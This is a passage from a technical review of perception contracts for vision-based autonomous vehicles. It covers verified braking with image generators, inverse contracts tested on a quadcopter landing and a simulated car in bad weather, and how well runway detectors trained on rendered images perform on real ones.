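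The car approaches a stationary obstacle. A network estimates the distance from a 32 by 32 image, and a controller brakes 20 times a second. The researchers divide the range of starting distances, up to 60 metres, and speeds, up to 30 metres a second, into 10,000 cells. They first simulate thousands of starting states in each cell to look for a collision. If they find none, they compute reachable sets forwards from the cell and, where that is inconclusive, work backwards from the collision. The table compares their results with those of Cai and colleagues, who introduced the problem in 2025.

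| | Grey GAN, Cai and colleagues | Grey GAN, Akinwande and colleagues | Colour world model, Akinwande and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells proved safe | 2,669 | 6,536 | 4,677 |
| Cells with a collision | 3,463 | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Cells undecided | 3,868 | 0 | 1,825 |
| Computing time (GPU-hours) | 374 | 1,043 | 550 |
| Root-mean-square pixel error, share of full brightness | 19% | 19% | 12% |
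| Structural similarity to simulator images (1 is perfect) | 0.449 | 0.449 | 0.823 |

Nearly all the undecided cells in the last column are cells the program had not yet reached. The cells with a collision are mostly weak evidence about vision, because by the paper's equations even full braking can't stop the car in time from just under a third of the starting states.

The complete result concerns the grey GAN, whose images resemble the simulator's much less than the world model's do. It shows that the verification method works, but it is weaker evidence about a car. The world model's images are more realistic, but they vary only in the height of the sun. Its training images all come from one simulated town and include no rain, fog or dirt on the lens. No latent value represents these missing conditions, so even a proof over every latent value doesn't cover them.

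The researchers also had to change the perception network, because the original benchmark uses one with an attention mechanism, which is hard to bound. In ten hours of computing, the program verified 10 cells with that network and 120 with a simpler one. The researchers obtained their proofs for the simpler network, whose average distance error was 0.38 metres, compared with 0.17 for the original.

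Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects the generator to the camera it replaces. Their evidence is a comparison of generated images with 2,487 simulator images from runs not used to train the generator. They also compare the perception network's distance estimates from generated and simulator images, but they show only the median and the middle half of the estimates, and a safety proof depends on the extremes. Similar images aren't enough either, because a small difference in pixels can sometimes cause a large difference in a network's output.

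### From error samples to image models

A more direct test would compute M(x) from the generator and measure the fraction of real images that give estimates inside it. This fraction is a conformance rate and has the same difficulties as any other. The generator derives the set of allowed estimates from stated conditions, such as the height of the sun, but only samples can show that estimates from real images fall within that set. For geometric models, engineers can measure the runway and calibrate the lens, which is easier than sampling every view, but they can't measure in advance everything else that might appear in the image.

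When engineers retrain the network, an ordinary perception contract needs new tests on images but no new proof. With an image model, the proof must be rerun, but the evidence about the images remains valid. This can be a good trade if real images are expensive and computing time is cheap.

The studies differ greatly in scale, and the largest images go with the least certain premise:

| Study | Image | Scene | Result | Premise left to test |
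|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dean and colleagues, 2019 | 800 × 600 | Simulated road, one repeating path | Bounded errors near the training data | The slope limit holds between samples |
| Chou and colleagues | 48 × 48, colour and depth | Five obstacles | Safe planned routes | The estimated constants are large enough |
| Santa Cruz and Shoukry | 16 × 16, black and white | Two runway edges | One unsafe condition avoided for 20 steps | The camera sees two clean lines |
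| Estornell and colleagues | 100 × 100, colour | A few moving parts | Limits on the state several steps ahead | The scene consists of flat cut-outs |
| Santa Cruz and colleagues | Black and white | One known flat sign | An error limit for every permitted pose | Few pixels differ from the ideal image |
| Akinwande and colleagues | 32 × 32, colour | Road with one obstacle | No collision from 4,677 of 10,000 cells | The generator covers what the camera records |

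## What happened when contracts were used on running systems

A vehicle in operation can't check its own perception contract M, because the allowed estimates depend on the true state, which the vehicle doesn't know. Researchers can check conformance only where a separate source, such as a simulator or a motion-capture system, records the true state. Two University of Illinois studies avoided this problem by inverting the contract. One used a real quadcopter, and the other used a simulated car in fog and rain.

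### Reading a contract backwards

An inverse contract starts from the estimate z, which the vehicle does know, and gives every state that could have produced it:

M⁻¹(z) = { x : z lies in M(x) }

By this definition, x is in M⁻¹(z) exactly when z is in M(x). So if the pipeline conforms to M, the true state is always in M⁻¹(z), and a controller can look for a command that is safe for every state in that set.

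Suppose the contract for the one-dimensional car allows an error of 0.1 at the lane centre, growing to 0.6 at the edge (0.1 + 0.5|y|). An estimate of 0.6 could come from any true offset between 0.33 and 1.4, or between 0.33 and 1 if the car is still in its lane. A car in its lane can therefore be up to 0.4 further out than the estimate but only up to 0.27 closer in, because the allowed error grows with distance from the centre.

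Anyone who has a contract as a formula can invert it like this. Both Illinois studies instead learned the inverse directly from recorded pairs of states and estimates, so it depends on how the vehicle moved during recording. Suppose fog makes the network output an offset of zero wherever the car is. A contract that holds at every state must then allow zero everywhere, so M⁻¹(0) is the whole lane. But if the car spent 99 per cent of its training time within 0.2 of the centre, a learned inverse can return "within 0.2 of the centre" and be right for 99 per cent of the pairs, while being wrong every time the car is near the edge.

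### Landing a quadcopter on a marker

In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) had a quadcopter 36 centimetres across find a landing pad with its camera. The quadcopter got its own position from a motion-capture system in the room but did not know where the pad was. The perception module was a standard program, not a neural network. It located a printed marker on the pad, similar to a QR code, and worked out its position.

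Most of the error came from timing. The camera and the motion-capture system were not synchronised, so the program combined each image with a position from a slightly different moment. If a quadcopter flies at 1 metre a second and the image is a tenth of a second old, the pad appears 10 centimetres from its true place. To land safely, the quadcopter had to switch off its motors inside a box only 10 centimetres wide and 5 centimetres high around the pad.

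The inverse contract is a small neural network. Its inputs are the quadcopter's state, including its speed, and the estimated position of the pad. Its outputs are a centre c and a matrix C, which define an ellipsoid that should contain the pad's true position p:

‖C (p − c)‖ ≤ 1

Sun and colleagues trained this network on 5,000 measurements from flights along planned paths, with the pad at a known position. The training penalised ellipsoids that missed the pad or barely included it, and also penalised volume to keep the ellipsoids small.

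They state the network's reliability as a theorem. With N independent samples, the true miss rate is, with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−2Nε²), no more than

average training loss + (12/α) L √(p/N) + ε

Here p is the number of parameters in the network, α sets how sharply the training penalises near misses, and L limits how fast the left side of the ellipsoid formula changes with the parameters. The last term is small enough, since ε can be 0.02 at 96 per cent confidence with 5,000 samples. The middle term is the problem, because a network of the size the paper describes has about 10,900 parameters, which makes that term about 18 times L/α. A miss rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is useless unless L/α is below about 0.06, and the paper gives neither L nor α. If L/α were 1, bringing the term down to 0.01 would take about 16 billion samples. The paper concludes that the quadcopter lands safely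 "with a high probability", but without L and α the theorem gives no figure for that probability.

The flight tests are better evidence. A pilot flew the quadcopter by hand while the researchers counted how often the ellipsoid missed the pad. With the camera settings used in training, the miss rate was 0.19 per cent. (The paper describes about 300 measurements, but one miss in 300 would be 0.33 per cent, so this test was probably larger.) The researchers then enlarged the camera's buffer, so that images reached the program later, and kept the pad, the room and the marker program the same. At buffer sizes of 2, 3, 4 and 5, the miss rate rose to 0.93, 2.05, 4.07 and 11.05 per cent. Few people would think to list buffer size among the environment parameters, but changing it raised the miss rate almost sixtyfold.

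For the landings, the quadcopter took a measurement and computed the ellipsoid. If the ellipsoid fitted inside a box of the target's size, the quadcopter flew to the middle of it and switched off the motors. Otherwise it flew only as far as the ellipsoid's surface, to avoid hitting the pad, and measured again. If the final ellipsoid contains the pad, geometry guarantees that the motors stop inside the target box.

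The quadcopter using the contract landed safely in all 10 trials, each with the pad in a new random place. A baseline that treated every measurement as nearly exact failed in 9 of 10. That difference is too large to be luck, but ten successes are only enough to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that at least 74 per cent of such landings are safe. The trials also don't isolate what the contract contributed. The baseline landed using its first measurement, while the quadcopter with the contract rejected its first and took a more accurate one. A fixed rule to stop, hover and measure again might have done as well, but the researchers did not test one.

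This landing depends on far fewer estimates than an aircraft's approach. If each flight needs three measurements and 0.19 per cent of measurements miss, at most 0.57 per cent of flights contain a miss. However, the quadcopter lands only when the ellipsoid is small, and small ellipsoids may miss more often than large ones. If one ellipsoid in ten were small enough for landing and all the misses were among those, the miss rate at landing would be 1.9 per cent.

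### Cruise control in fog and rain

Miao and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to a simulated car that keeps its lane and follows another car. Miao had already reported the main result in *Safe autonomy*, a master's thesis from April 2024.

In the CARLA driving simulator, the car used LaneNet to find the lane and YOLOv8n to find the car ahead. These two networks, together with a depth camera, estimated the car's heading, its offset from the lane centre and its distance from the car ahead. A run counted as unsafe if the car left its lane or came within a car's length of the one in front.

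At each step, the correction works as follows:

1. Compute the set of states that could have produced the estimate, and discard those outside the invariant R.
2. Choose the riskiest remaining state, such as the one closest to the edge of the lane or to the car ahead.
3. Give that state to the controller as if it were the true one.

The theorem guarantees that the car stays in R if the vision pipeline conforms to the contract, the controller keeps the car in R when it has perfect information, and any command that is safe in one state is also safe in every state that the measure of risk ranks as less risky.

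The condition on risk is natural for braking, because a car that brakes hard enough for a gap of 10 metres will not hit a car that is really 20 metres ahead. Steering is different, because the car can leave its lane on either side. Suppose the one-dimensional car could be anywhere from −0.8 to 1. The riskiest offset is 1, so the controller moves the car by 0.5 in the negative direction. If the car is really at −0.8, this takes it to −1.3, outside the lane. Distance from the lane centre, which the paper gives as an example of a risk measure, therefore meets the condition only when all the possible states are on the same side of the centre. In the experiments, the measure combined heading, offset and the gap ahead, with weights that Miao and colleagues chose by trial. They did not prove that this measure met the condition.

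The inverse contract was learned from 5,000 pairs of states and estimates, recorded in three hours of simulated driving with a safe controller across 20 kinds of weather and three road shapes. 80 per cent of the pairs were used to train a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed values. Each random draw of the weights gives a different state for the same estimate, and these states make up the set of possible states. The set contained the true state 91.2 per cent of the time on driving scenarios outside the training data.

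This network's only inputs are the three estimates, so it has no direct information about fog. If the vision system produces the same estimates in fog and in sunshine, the network gives the same set of possible states, even if the estimates are much less reliable in fog. The quadcopter's inverse contract had an advantage because its inputs included speed, the cause of the large timing errors.

Miao and colleagues tested a car in 54 scenarios, combining three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering methods. With perfect information, the car was safe in all of them. With its vision system alone, it was safe in the 9 scenarios with clear skies and unsafe in the other 45. They chose the five bad-weather settings to be extreme, so 45 out of 54 is not an estimate of how often such a car fails on the road.

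The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe, or 73 per cent. It cost little time: in those 33, the car took on average 2.8 per cent longer to finish than it did with perfect information. The rescued scenarios were very unevenly spread:

| Steering method | Left curve | Right curve | Straight road | Total rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure pursuit | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
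| Stanley | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 12 of 15 |
| Simplified kinematic steering | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 15 of 15 |

Miao and colleagues examined the logs of the 12 remaining failures and attributed all of them to non-conformance, meaning that the true state was at some point outside the computed set. Of all the contract studies, this one comes closest to measuring the consequences of a contract violation. More than a quarter of the hard scenarios ended in a collision or a lane departure, even with a correction designed to be safe for every state the contract allows.

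The logs don't establish the cause, though. At a conformance rate of 91.2 per cent, about one estimate in 11 violates the contract. If violations were independent, only one run in a hundred would get through even 50 estimates without one. The 33 rescued runs therefore probably contained violations as well, but the paper doesn't report how many. Kinematic steering succeeded in every road and weather setting where pure pursuit failed, with the same vision system and learned contract. It either kept the car in states where the contract held or worked despite the violations. Replaying the 12 failures with the true state added to the set wherever it was missing would test whether the violations caused them. If the car still crashed, the fault would lie in another premise, such as the condition on risk.

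The 91.2 per cent is also an average, and the paper gives no separate figure for the five extreme settings. Because a safe controller produced the training data, the pairs may include few states close to the lane's edge or the car ahead. A failing vision system leads to those states, and the loss of exchangeability matters most there.

### Checking the estimate against the runway's shape

A learned inverse contract can fail without warning when conditions change, because it doesn't check the estimate against an independent fact. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) uses the known shape of the runway for this check.

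Their neural network finds points such as the runway's corners in the image and estimates how uncertain each position is. They warn that these uncertainties are reliable only on images like those the network has learned from. On unfamiliar images, the network can be confident and badly wrong. They therefore adapted a check that satellite navigation receivers use to detect faulty signals:

1. Find the camera position and orientation that best fit the detected points.
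2. Calculate where the points would appear in the image from there.
3. Reject the estimate if the detected points are further from those places than their stated uncertainties can explain.

The four runway corners give eight coordinates in the image, and the camera's position and orientation have six unknowns, which leaves two spare quantities for the check. If the network places one corner on a nearby taxiway, the four points usually no longer fit a runway of the right size, and the system rejects them.

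The check doesn't require knowing the true state, so it works in flight. But it can only detect errors that don't fit any possible position of the aircraft. If all four corners shift as they would if the aircraft were 20 metres to the left, the fit is perfect and the estimate passes. At an airport with two parallel runways of the same size, a network that locks on to the wrong one could produce this kind of error.

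### Rendered runways and real ones

Most contracts for aircraft come from rendered images, so their use on a real aircraft depends on whether vision errors are about the same size in real images as in rendered ones. Research on runway detection provides direct evidence on this, although it measures something simpler than a contract. A detector draws a box around the runway, and later stages use the box to find the corners and then the aircraft's position. The usual score is average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises as more boxes closely match the true ones.

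Much of this research uses *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023), a public collection of images for landing systems. Its 14,433 training images all come from Google Earth, which also supplied images for one of the landing contracts. The first version included only about a hundred frames from real landings, taken from web videos.

The detector in *YOLO-RWY* (2024) was trained only on the rendered LARD images. It scored 76.0 on new rendered images, 61.1 on real images in ordinary conditions and 41.3 on a set of difficult real images. Further training on real images raised the score on the difficult set to 57.9. The test sets contain different landings, so the rendering may not explain the whole gap. Even so, anyone who tested this detector only on rendered images would have expected much better results than it achieved on real ones.

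In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, a study with Airbus, Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) obtained a more favourable result for rendered images. Their real photographs came from a camera-equipped aircraft that flew to airports in the United States, and they rendered other images with the flight simulator X-Plane 12. They tested each detector on 200 real photographs taken by day and 200 taken at night, from eight airports not in the training data. No detector was trained on real photographs taken at night.

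| Training images | Score on real day images | Score on real night images |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 real, by day | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| 10,000 rendered, half by night | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Both | 66.8 | 43.4 |
| Both, with training that aligns real and rendered runways | 67.5 | 43.8 |

By day, the detector trained on rendered runway images did about as well as the one trained on real photographs, so the rendered images evidently contain much of the information a network needs to detect real runways. At night, the detector trained on real daytime photographs almost stopped working, which shows that even real training images need to cover the conditions of use. Rendered night images recovered a good part of the loss, but not all of it.

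A detector can learn a lot from rendered images even if its errors on them poorly predict its errors on real images. A perception contract needs the errors on both to agree. None of these scores can be converted into a position error in metres, because a slightly misplaced box may not harm the position estimate, while a missing box leaves the later stages without input.

Renderers also differ from one another. In *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) produced about 110,000 images with five programs: Google Earth, Bing Maps, ArcGIS, X-Plane and Microsoft's Flight Simulator. They gave every program the same list of aircraft positions, so the images differ mainly in how each program draws the scene. A detector trained only on X-Plane images did well on other X-Plane images and poorly on those from the other four programs. Training on all five gave the best average result.

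Several of the taxiing studies used images from X-Plane, and the error limits that Lin and colleagues used were also based on X-Plane images. The detector experiment doesn't show that those limits are wrong, but it is a good reason to render the same states with a second program and count how many estimates still satisfy the contract. If the conformance rate drops when only the rendering style changes, it will probably drop on a real taxiway too.

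Testing a contract on real images is harder, because every image needs a record of the true state. Ducoffe and colleagues could label the runway's corners in their web videos by hand, but the videos come without the aircraft's position. Chigot and colleagues had GPS positions, but their photographs are private, and they report that poor calibration and cloud could cause errors in the labels. The record must be much more accurate than the contract's tolerance. If a contract allows an error of 1 metre near the ground and the record is wrong by 2 metres, an engineer can learn very little from the count of conforming estimates.

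### Describing the conditions of use

A landing system's operating design domain consists of the aircraft's permitted positions and angles, the runway types, and the weather and light. Ducoffe and colleagues defined one as a cone in front of the runway, with ranges for six quantities: the distance to the runway, two angles for the aircraft's path, and three for its orientation. They restricted it to clear daylight, with only one runway to detect and all of it in view.

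Three years later, Bougacha and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the first version, wrote that its choice of positions had led to unrealistic landings, which made it hard to judge how well a detector would do in real use. They added that airports with two or more runways handle 80 per cent of commercial air traffic, so a domain with a single runway leaves out most of it. The new version covers 260 airports and allows the aircraft to bank by up to 30 degrees far from the runway, up from 10. A contract checked on images from the old domain would have to be checked again on new images before anyone could claim it for the new one.

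The new domain still includes only good weather, partly because some of the five programs can't render any other kind. The researchers sampled positions and angles uniformly within this domain, as Hsieh and colleagues did for lane keeping. The LARD software can also take positions from flight recordings, such as recorded broadcasts from airliners, but these contain few of the bad approaches in which a vision system is most likely to fail.

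Ducoffe and colleagues mention research reports by the company Daedalean with the US Federal Aviation Administration and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency on how to certify a vision-based landing system, though neither the networks nor the training images are public. Bougacha and colleagues describe a procedure by Cappi and colleagues that derives requirements for the images in a dataset from the limits on the whole landing system. Perception contracts could add a tolerance for each part of the domain these requirements cover, specifying how many metres of error the controller can handle there and therefore how accurate the reference positions must be.

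Regulators and companies have also proposed development processes for systems that learn from data, but Valentin and colleagues say that building a real system that satisfies them remains a challenge. Nautilus reported that Boeing planned to test the Illinois group's method on an experimental aircraft. Such a flight could produce the images that the contract studies lack if the aircraft carried an accurate position recorder. Some of those images could come from approaches that a pilot deliberately flies badly.
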